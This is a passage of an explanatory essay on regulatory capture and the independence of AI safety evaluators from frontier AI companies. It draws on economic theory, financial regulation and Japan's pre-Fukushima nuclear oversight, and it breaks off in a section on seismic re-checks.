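# Keeping AI Safety Regulators Independent of the Companies They Oversee

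## What is regulatory capture, and who checks AI companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Economists, historians and political scientists developed the idea by studying American railways, trucking and airlines. Commentators have since applied it to the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and nuclear power. The idea now comes up in arguments about frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and about the few bodies that test those models or review the companies' safety practices.

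A safety regulator is useful because its judgement is independent of the company's. Most people cannot tell whether a reactor or an AI model is safe, and the company that built it has a large stake in the answer. If regulators come to weigh risk as the company does, they will approve whatever the company would have approved alone. The public may then be worse off than with no regulator, because people will believe that someone independent has checked the product.

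Regulatory capture does not require bribery. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reprint the letter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, but caution that it shows only what one interested observer expected, not whether the commission came to side with the railroads.

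### Stigler's market for regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He treated regulation as a good that is bought and sold, with industries as the buyers. Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry might want that power for four purposes: to get cash subsidies, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitute products (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) and to fix prices. Subsidies are less attractive because new firms can enter the industry and share them, while control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

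The sellers are political parties, which need votes and resources. An industry can offer both through campaign contributions, fund-raising and efforts to rally its own people. The consumers who lose mostly do nothing, because a rule that costs each of them a few dollars is not worth studying. But a legislator who refuses ten large industries can expect all ten to support a more obliging successor.

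Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so he expected tighter limits where rail hauls were short, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Across the 48 states, all three factors were related to the limits as he expected. Together they accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected railways more openly, allowing a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

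Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have identified the article with the idea ever since. Stigler saw no point in preaching to commissioners who favoured the railways. He thought a different commission would need different political support, and commissioners whose rewards did not depend on their services to the industry.

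In Stigler's account, firms mostly want more regulation because it shuts out rivals. Many recent complaints are instead that firms want fewer rules, or rules that nobody enforces. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. AI policy has seen accusations of both kinds. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and asked what capture of US policy would look like. Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none, whereas public debate had focused on large AI companies seeking heavy licensing rules to block smaller ones.

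### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This test is stricter than Stigler's, which deduces a law's true purpose from its effects by looking at who gains. Carpenter and Moss build on the economist Roger Noll's 1989 objection that every regulation benefits somebody, so an investigator who looks for winners is almost certain to find them.

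Anyone alleging capture must therefore show three things. They must state what the public interest required, in a form that others could prove wrong. They must show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry. And they must give evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the move and caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's satisfaction with a decision doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of US workplace limits on cotton dust. Once the large textile firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi took their silence as a sign that the rule now protected them from newcomers. He may have been right, but the firms may also have stayed quiet out of inertia, because American law is generally hard to change, or because the public broadly supported the rule. Similarly, a developer will be pleased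 when an evaluator clears its model, whether the model was safe enough to release or the evaluator had too little time or used a poor test.

To show that the clearance was a case of capture, one would need to know what an evaluator free of the company's influence would have concluded about the same model. Engstrom (2013), who called capture a much-abused idea, stressed that such claims always rest on a difficult counterfactual. The counterfactual is especially hard to construct for AI because nobody has settled the baseline. Wei's experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first in its list of gaps. It is hard to show that an evaluator has moved from the public's standard to the company's when the public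 has not said how much risk it accepts.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and says that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they find industry's role hard to prove.

The requirement of intent is the most contestable part of the definition. Carpenter and Moss apply it even to cultural capture, which works through shared beliefs, identity and social ties, without payment or threats. Under their definition, regulators who slid into the industry's way of thinking were not captured if no firm set out to bring that about, though a resulting reactor meltdown would do just as much damage. They accept that this high bar may miss real cases, but reply that false diagnoses are currently more common. The bar is reasonable for a scholar assigning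 responsibility after the event. Someone designing an inspectorate needs to know whether the arrangement leaves inspectors exposed to the industry's influence, and can act on the answer before any company has exploited it. For safety work it makes sense to define capture by its result, as the first sentence above does, and to keep the three-part test for accusations against particular companies.

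Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public still gains from having it, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. An evaluator who somewhat favors the companies may therefore still be worth keeping and reforming.

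### Four channels of influence

Industry influence reaches a regulator through money, people, information and access, and shared beliefs.

Money can influence regulators through fees, budgets and contracts, or through threats to any of these. An inspector whose income depends on the inspected company has a reason to be lenient regardless of the evidence. Threats can also be political or legal. In some economic models, a regulator who wants to serve the public holds back for fear of retaliation.

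The second channel is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Officials who hope for a job in the industry may go easy on it. Officials who come from the industry bring knowledge that the regulator usually needs, but they may also remain loyal to it.

Information and access matter because a regulator can judge only what it can see, and the company often decides what that is. AI companies have unusually strong influence through this channel. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid findings that would put the next round of access at risk. The paper's definition of independent evaluation therefore requires the freedom to reach and publish a judgement, the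 means to run and repeat the tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so.

Regulatory capture is hardest to observe when it happens through shared beliefs, because the people affected may not notice. A regulator who has worked alongside an industry for years may no longer be able to see its problems differently from the way the industry does.

Wei and colleagues sort the mechanisms a little differently. They group donations, threats and the revolving door as incentives, and add direct lobbying as a separate category. Agenda-setting, or influence over which questions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of their 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, the management of information in 9 and the status of industry figures in 7. Neither donations nor job offers were among the six channels that came up most often. The sample is small, and the interviews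 concerned influence over national policy, which is broader than influence over one evaluator's report. Most of the experts thought US policy on general-purpose AI was not captured at the time, but they worried about how much influence industry already had.

### Independence on paper and in practice

The usual defence against capture is to make the regulator independent, which can mean two things. Formal independence is the protection a regulator has on paper, such as fixed terms of office, its own budget and separation from a ministry. Actual independence is how far the regulator makes and enforces decisions in practice that the industry or the government dislikes.

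Formal independence is the easier kind to measure. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index that scores a regulator's statute on factors such as how long its head serves, who can dismiss that person, who can overturn its decisions and where its budget comes from. Across Western Europe, country medians ranged from under 0.3 in Germany and Austria to over 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. Regulators of energy, telecoms and finance generally scored higher than regulators of food safety and the environment.

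It is less clear whether the formal protections work. Gilardi and Maggetti compared formal and actual independence from politicians for 16 regulators and found a weak positive relationship that was not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than its statute suggested, while the Dutch telecoms agency was less so. With only 16 cases and an estimate smaller than its margin of error, the data fit a fairly strong link about as well as no link.

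In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) studied agencies in seven sectors and 17 countries and found that formal independence helps to predict actual independence. So do a strong rule of law and a political system in which many actors can block a decision. To cover so many agencies, they used a simple proxy for actual independence, the turnover of agency heads, and in particular how often a head left within six months of a change of government. This proxy picks up cases where a minister replaces an unwelcome official, but it would miss an official who stays for ten years and never does anything unwelcome.

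Both of these comparisons concern independence from politicians, which an agency can have without being independent of the industry. Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, found that European agencies were well insulated from elected politicians, but the evidence on their dealings with business was more mixed. The two kinds of independence can even conflict. In the index that Gilardi and Maggetti describe, an agency funded by fees from the firms it regulates counts as more independent than one funded by a government grant, because ministers cannot cut its funding, but the fees also make it dependent on those firms. Hanretty and Koop likewise acknowledge that dependence on regulated firms may strengthen an agency's position against politicians.

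### Who checks AI companies in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government directorate founded in 2023, tests advanced models, often before release, and researches their risks. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with the companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Third-party evaluators outside government include METR, a Californian non-profit, and Apollo Research, a London group, and some evaluators now have staff working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The newest kind of checker is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or companies against set criteria. US states passed their first laws on IVOs only recently.

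Of these, the EU AI Office has by far the clearest power to compel companies. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from developers, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and impose fines. Legal power does not guarantee technical expertise, though. Adan and colleagues, who studied three joint testing exercises by government AI institutes, cite the AI Office as an example of a participant that ran tests others had designed. Private evaluators have only the rights that their agreements with a company give them, and an IVO's power over companies depends on the law that licenses it.

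The British institute cannot compel companies to do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, all of which relied on the companies' goodwill. The Commons committee also noted in November that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about its safety. This may change. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that ministers had tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

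American arrangements are also voluntary. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The underlying order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not publish the framework when it was finished, so outsiders could not examine its terms (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), a largely favourable comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a path toward self-regulation.

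Pressure on the American testers has also come from the government. In November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that officials at a Commerce Department centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is probably CAISI under a new name. The request came even though the article describes the centre as an independent division of the department. The White House is not neutral, since it had released the Joint Commitment together with the companies a month earlier. If testers answer to the White House, companies could influence them without dealing with them directly.

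## How do regulators come to share an industry's assumptions?

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over the late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant the fees had to comply only with the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

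*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the law professor James Kwak, opens with this case. Kwak argues that federal agencies gave different parts of the financial sector what they wanted for most of the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. Corruption is not needed to explain this, since one could argue in good faith that exempting banks from fifty states' fee rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak wants to explain why officials who had to choose between plausible views of the public interest so regularly chose the industry's.

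He attributes this to cultural capture, arguing that regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, or people in their social networks. For example, a bank's lawyer and an official may have attended the same law school, the lawyer may earn several times as much, and their children may be at the same school. Any one of these alone could tilt the official's judgement.

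### Identity, status and relationships

Psychologists have shown many times that when experimenters sort strangers into groups on trivial grounds, participants favour their own group, giving its members more money and punishing them less. Swiss army officer trainees who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees.

A regulator's sense of identity affects both whom she trusts and what she takes her job to be. An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to the argument that late fees keep credit cheap than one who sees herself as the defender of ordinary borrowers, even if both want borrowers to be better off. Before 2010, no federal agency had consumer protection in finance as its main task, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. Kwak describes a visit that staff of the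 new consumer bureau made to a large financial company that year. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the company's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." By contrast, people who apply to work at the Environmental Protection Agency often already hold strong views about protecting the environment.

Status influences people even when it is unearned. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their answers in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and the stars received better offers in a bargaining game. People also copy high-status people, especially on subjects they find hard to learn about for themselves. Finance had money and glamour, and by the 1990s it had Nobel laureates too. Kwak's example is value-at-risk, a family of statistical models that banks use to estimate how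 much they might lose. The old rule treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between that rule and a new method that famous economists supported but nobody had tested in practice.

Relationships matter because people care what their regular contacts think of them. In a study of supermarket cashiers, a cashier's speed depended on how productive the colleagues sitting directly behind her were, but only if their shifts often overlapped. Regulators' regular contacts come mostly from industry. In early 2011 the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, guessed that more than 90% of 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Consumer groups can make themselves heard while Congress is debating a law,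 but few can afford to keep visiting an agency for years afterwards.

These experiments make each mechanism believable, but none shows that it changed a banking rule. Kwak does not claim that cultural capture was the main cause of deregulation, since academic finance also seemed to justify free markets, think tanks promoted them, and elected presidents appointed officials who already believed in them. He also acknowledges that human sociability changes little from decade to decade, so it cannot explain a change on its own. He thinks its effect grew because products became more complex, lobbying budgets rose, and the pay gap between banks and agencies widened.

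He expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators and industry representatives are alike and have many social ties, where the industry has high status and an admired purpose, and where the issues are technically complex. Frontier AI meets at least the complexity and status conditions, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised status as one channel of capture.

### Depending on the industry for information

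Regulators could come to think like bankers, even if they dislike them, when banks supply their data, models and vocabulary. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty (2013) describes three responses to the financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, opponents of intervention wanted to do little beyond ending bailouts, and a middle group wanted to give the existing agencies more capacity and power. The middle group largely won with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but its approach depends on agencies being able to build their own expertise.

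Regulators may adopt an industry's assumptions because they have little ability to predict the effects of policy themselves. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) models this situation. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would lead to, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wanted, because an agency that cannot foresee the effects of its own rule has reason to stay close to what the firm already does. The model produces this result without assuming any friendship with the firm or admiration for it.

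In the model, tough regulators also end up with less to learn from. When the agency's preferences differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the firm's findings against it. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2019) identifies a related problem. Companies pay to produce information partly because it helps them influence regulation, so a regulator sealed off from their influence will also lose some of that information.

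In McCarty's model, the firm understands its own business, but real firms make mistakes, and a regulator that relies on their tools will inherit those mistakes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the large investment banks use internal models to calculate their capital. In exchange, it gained new oversight powers, which Kwak says it barely used. If a bank's model left out the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices, the SEC's figures would leave it out as well.

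The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described another danger, that companies will send an agency so much technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law.

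This is good news about public comments, but anyone can supply citations. An evaluator most needs a company's unpublished test results and access to its unreleased models, which only the company can provide.

### What a shared blind spot costs

A checker adds safety by catching what the company missed. Suppose that a company misses 10% of hazards, and that a checker of equal skill also misses 10%. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both will miss the same hazard 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss a hazard is

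p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the rate at which each of them misses hazards and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to the correlation. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the result is 0.01 + 0.072 = 0.082, or about 8%.

| Correlation between misses | Hazards that both miss | Share of the company's misses that the checker catches |
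|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, but a less skilled checker with a different outlook can be more useful. If a checker misses 30% of hazards but those misses are unrelated to the company's, only 3% of all hazards go undetected.

The calculation assumes that both parties miss hazards at the same rate, that somebody fixes whatever either of them finds, and that false alarms do no harm. The correlation of 0.8 is an illustration, not a measurement. A high correlation would not prove capture, because some hazards are hard for anyone to spot, and even unconnected reviewers would tend to miss the same ones. Independence can remove only the overlap that comes from shared assumptions, data and methods, but that part can be large. If both sides believe that a certain accident cannot happen, as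 Japan's nuclear utilities and regulators did under what critics called the "safety myth", neither will look for it.

### Evidence from Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure Kwak's first mechanism among regulators. They sent an anonymous survey to all financial supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Netherlands' financial markets authority, and analysed 254 responses. The average respondent had spent almost five years in the financial industry before joining.

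The researchers measured how strongly supervisors identified with the financial sector by asking how far they agreed with statements such as that criticism of the sector feels like a personal insult, or that they usually say "we" when talking about it. They also asked how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not get performance ratings from managers, so they asked supervisors to rate their own work as their boss would.

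Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with the industry more, though the link was modest. An extra 6.4 years in finance (one standard deviation) was associated with identification 0.18 standard deviations higher. Each extra standard deviation of identification was associated with performance 0.17 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of experience on performance of only about −0.03 standard deviations.

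The indirect effect was −0.07 among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession and −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero, among those who identified strongly with it. Longer-serving supervisors identified slightly more with the industry, so Veltrop and de Haan doubt that a cooling-off period would weaken this identification much. They recommend training and professional bodies that strengthen supervisors' pride in their own work.

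The first link, from industry experience to identification, is the more convincing one, because people know how many years they worked at a bank and the finding is what one would expect. The evidence for the second link, from identification to performance, is shaky. The simple correlation between the two was only −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The negative link appears in an analysis that also controls for professional identity, which tends to be higher among people who identify with the sector and among people who rate their performance highly. These ratings agreed only weakly (0.17) with the formal evaluations that respondents reported. Most importantly, performance is not the same as strictness, since a boss in an agency that had become lenient might give lenient supervisors the highest marks.

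Later research at two Dutch supervisory agencies added an experiment and measured leniency directly. Supervisors who identified with the sector were more lenient. Again, industry experience was less strongly linked to leniency among supervisors with a strong professional identity.

Identification can also bias inspectors who have no link to an industry. In a study that Carnegie Mellon University summarised in 2025, inspectors favoured the regulated parties they identified with more closely, apparently along national lines, even though they had no financial motive or earlier relationship with them. The less professional inspectors became stricter after an accident, which suggests they had been the more lenient ones before it. That would fit the Dutch findings.

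### Capture or honest persuasion?

A regulator may agree with an industry because the industry is right. Kwak wrote in a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, that the hard part of writing his chapter was telling cultural capture apart from ordinary ideology, where regulators act on their own view of the world.

In principle, persuasion and cultural capture differ in what would change a regulator's mind. A regulator persuaded by an argument should accept it equally from a stranger and drop it when the evidence turns against it, while a regulator influenced by identity or status responds to who is speaking. One can therefore test for cultural capture by having different people make the same argument or judge the same evidence.

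American banking offers a natural version of the second test. By law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks on a fixed schedule. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* compares their ratings and finds that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Differences between the banks cannot easily explain that gap, because both supervisors examined the same banks in quick succession. The comparison does not show why state supervisors were softer. They may have been closer to local bankers, but they may also have had fewer staff or worried more about the local economy. A similar check would be possible for AI if evaluators with and without ties to a company judged the same test results with the company's name removed.

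Individual cases are much harder to settle. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. A Fed vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and Fed policy did not change. The prestige of financial liberalisation may have closed economists' minds to his argument, but it is equally possible that they considered it and disagreed.

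Kwak thought the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called Abacus was a clearer case of cultural capture. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) discusses internal emails in which the head of the SEC team argued for leniency on the ground that such defendants were mostly good people who had done one bad thing. A colleague, James Kidney, had warned against adopting "the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". Kwak granted that the SEC might have lost the broader case that Kidney wanted to bring. He also conceded what he called the identification problem, which is that regulatory decisions always have several explanations, each sufficient on its own. Part of the problem, he acknowledged, is that nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

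Critics find this a serious weakness. If the influence is unconscious, an accused regulator cannot clear herself by denying it, and any decision that pleases the industry starts to look like evidence against her. People who lose an argument before an agency can then call its staff captured without answering the staff's reasons. Philip Wallach, reviewing Carpenter and Moss's volume, called it a case study in how the authority of social science becomes "rhetorical weaponry". Reiss (2014) goes further and objects to using the word "capture" for any close relationship between regulator and industry, because the word implies the relationship is bad before anyone has looked at its benefits.

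Kwak replies that an influence can be real even if it is hard to test for. If a government guards only against bribery, lobbyists have every reason to use other kinds of influence. He says it might still be right to ignore cultural capture, but this should be a deliberate choice rather than a default. His argument justifies taking precautions, but not accusing officials of being captured. For instance, he suggests that agencies appoint independent devil's advocates, who would force officials to defend their decisions with evidence. An agency can do that without deciding whether any of its staff have been captured, and it is useful even if none have.

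## Why did Japan's nuclear regulator accept the industry's view of safety?

Cultural capture is hard to prove partly because officials seldom write down how they came to agree with an industry. Japan's nuclear regulators left a partial record, which a parliamentary inquiry obtained after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and ran the plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and some 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level. The water knocked out most of the emergency generators, along with cooling pumps and switchgear. Without electricity the operators could not keep the reactors cool. Three of the six reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

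The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) was the first independent commission of inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet. Its ten members took office in December 2011. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor, chaired the commission, and the other members included a seismologist, two lawyers, a former ambassador and a resident of one of the towns beside the plant. In six months, the members and their staff interviewed 1,167 people for a total of more than 900 hours, made nine visits to nuclear plants, questioned 38 witnesses in public and sent over 2,000 requests for documents. They also used their legal power to demand documents 13 times.

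NAIIC published its findings in July 2012. The English summary, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), and the full Japanese text, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, sometimes name different regulators for the same act. NAIIC gives the Japanese text precedence when they differ.

### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) reviewed and inspected Japan's commercial reactors. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which supervised the electric utilities and promoted nuclear power. Experts at the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guidelines and rechecked NISA's reviews, but they could not give orders to the utilities.

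The NSC was created in an earlier attempt to make safety oversight independent. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the Diet rewrote the nuclear laws in 1978 after a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* alarmed the public. The reform moved safety advice to the NSC from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also planned Japan's nuclear programme. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares the four main inquiries into the 2011 accident. One of these, by a private think tank, found that nobody had clearly divided the work between NISA and the NSC, so it was often unclear who was responsible for a question.

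Japanese civil servants usually change posts every few years, and NISA's career officials moved around METI in the same way, which made it hard to build up technical knowledge. Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's head at the time, left the prime minister's office soon after the accident began and went back to his agency. He told NAIIC that he came from the administrative side and lacked the technical knowledge to advise. Richard Meserve, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gave evidence to the same inquiry about his old agency, where most staff were specialists who spent their careers on nuclear safety. Rotation also tied an official's prospects to METI. Someone who had held up a reactor while at NISA might later work beside colleagues whose job was to get reactors running.

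Retirement jobs also tied regulators to the industry. Under *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), a Japanese form of the revolving door, ministries found senior officials well-paid jobs in the industries they had overseen. Toru Ishida, who ran METI's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and resigned a few months later, after the accident. But there is little evidence that such jobs changed particular decisions in Japan. NAIIC did not include them among its three main reasons why regulators resisted new safety rules. Those reasons were that regulators knew less than the utilities, that they wanted to avoid lawsuits over plants they had already approved, and that NISA belonged to METI.

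The utilities knew much more than the regulators. The private inquiry, as Lukner and Sakaki report, stressed that the utilities had far more money and technical staff. The utilities could also act together through their lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

### The safety myth

The safety myth was the belief that a severe accident, meaning one that badly damages a reactor's core, could not happen in Japan. The private inquiry traced the myth to the 1950s, when the government began to promote nuclear power as a dream energy source. Officials and engineers later dismissed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as irrelevant because they considered Japan's technology superior. They blamed only the plant's operator when workers at a uranium plant in Tokaimura set off a nuclear chain reaction in 1999.

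Regulators and utilities both had practical reasons to maintain the safety myth. Towns had agreed to host reactors on the understanding that they were safe, and a realistic evacuation drill might make residents doubt it. Opponents of nuclear power were suing to close plants, and if a regulator required a new safeguard, the plaintiffs could ask why the reactor had been allowed to run without it. NAIIC found that the utilities feared this argument too, and also feared that new rules would force existing reactors to shut down for costly work.

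The myth shaped the standards. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC at the time of the accident, admitted to NAIIC that the NSC's guidelines were defective and had been written in a way that allowed plants to be built. Under the 1964 guideline for choosing sites, reviewers were asked to imagine an accident so bad that it was thought technically inconceivable, but the real accident released far more radiation.

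No one can know how many officials believed the myth. A belief that an organisation has defended in court and in town halls for decades can steer its decisions even if some of its staff privately doubt it. This makes it harder to distinguish cultural capture from self-interest in Japan, where both favoured the same decisions.

### Utilities wrote the case against blackout rules

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating current at a plant, from both the grid and the emergency generators. The NSC's 1990 design guideline did not require plants to withstand a long blackout. The NSC assumed that the grid would recover quickly or that backup power would suffice, as The Japan Times reported in *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011). American regulators, by contrast, had adopted a rule on blackouts in July 1988, according to the AESJ, Japan's society of nuclear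 scientists and engineers.

In 1991 the NSC set up a working group to look at blackouts again, and staff from TEPCO and another utility, Kansai Electric, took part. The group's 1993 report, translated in the online discussion *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*, listed the US blackout regulation among the reasons for studying the subject. It also listed American risk studies in which blackouts contributed heavily to the risk of core damage at some plants.

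In October 1992 the NSC's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why Japan need not prepare for blackouts longer than 30 minutes. TEPCO answered that plants would be safe enough if operators ran them properly, and Kansai Electric said the risk was extremely low. The working group put TEPCO's text into its report and left the guideline unchanged. The request became public only in June 2012, when The Japan Times described it in *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps*. Madarame apologised for it. The English summary of NAIIC's report attributes the request to NISA, which did not exist until 2001, but the Japanese text correctly names the NSC.

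Regulators had another chance to reconsider the risk of a blackout after one at a Taiwanese plant in 2001. A NISA official told the NSC that Japanese reactors could cope without power for five to eight hours, depending on the type, and that Japanese grid failures usually lasted about 30 minutes. The NSC did not pursue the matter. The comparison was fair for an ordinary grid failure, but it did not cover an earthquake or flood that disabled the grid and the generators together, as happened at Fukushima.

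Of the decisions NAIIC examined, this one best fits capture by shared belief. Nobody has shown that the utilities pressed for the 1992 letter. The secretariat had already chosen its answer and wanted reasons for it. Lack of expertise explains why officials asked the utilities for a draft, but not why they asked for only one side of the argument. The working group also had the American evidence.

### Severe-accident measures stayed voluntary

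The IAEA defines five layers of defence for nuclear reactors. The first three prevent accidents and control those the designers planned for. The fourth deals, inside the plant, with accidents more severe than the design allows for, and the fifth deals with their effects on the surrounding area. NAIIC found that the NSC took no action even though it knew Japan had only the first three layers in place.

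In 1991 an NSC panel decided that measures against severe accidents should rest on the operators' technical skill and that regulators should not prescribe their details. According to the AESJ's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, the NSC then strongly recommended these measures but left utilities to adopt them voluntarily. The utilities prepared for operator errors and equipment faults, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the equipment they installed for severe accidents was weaker than the ordinary safety equipment it was meant to replace, so the backup was likely to fail first.

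A voluntary approach is not capture in itself, since a regulator may sensibly think that operators know their own plants best and that detailed rules would discourage them from improvising in an emergency. The evidence of capture is stronger for 2010, when the regulators were moving towards binding rules, as other countries had, and the Federation of Electric Power Companies lobbied to slow them down. NAIIC found that the utilities repeatedly planned to negotiate for rules that would not cause trouble in court or force changes to existing reactors that would reduce their operating time.

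This comes closest to the deliberate push by industry that Carpenter and Moss require as proof of capture. The push's effect is less clear, because the accident happened while the two sides were still negotiating. The regulators had also changed course and were proposing rules that the utilities did not want, which suggests that they were not wholly captured by then.

### Seismic re-checks slipped by years

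Engineers designed the oldest Fukushima reactors in the 1960s, when seismologists thought the area had few earthquakes. The design allowed for ground shaking of 265 gal, about 27% of the acceleration due to gravity. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) rewrote its earthquake guideline, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) asked every utility to re-check its existing reactors against the new version.

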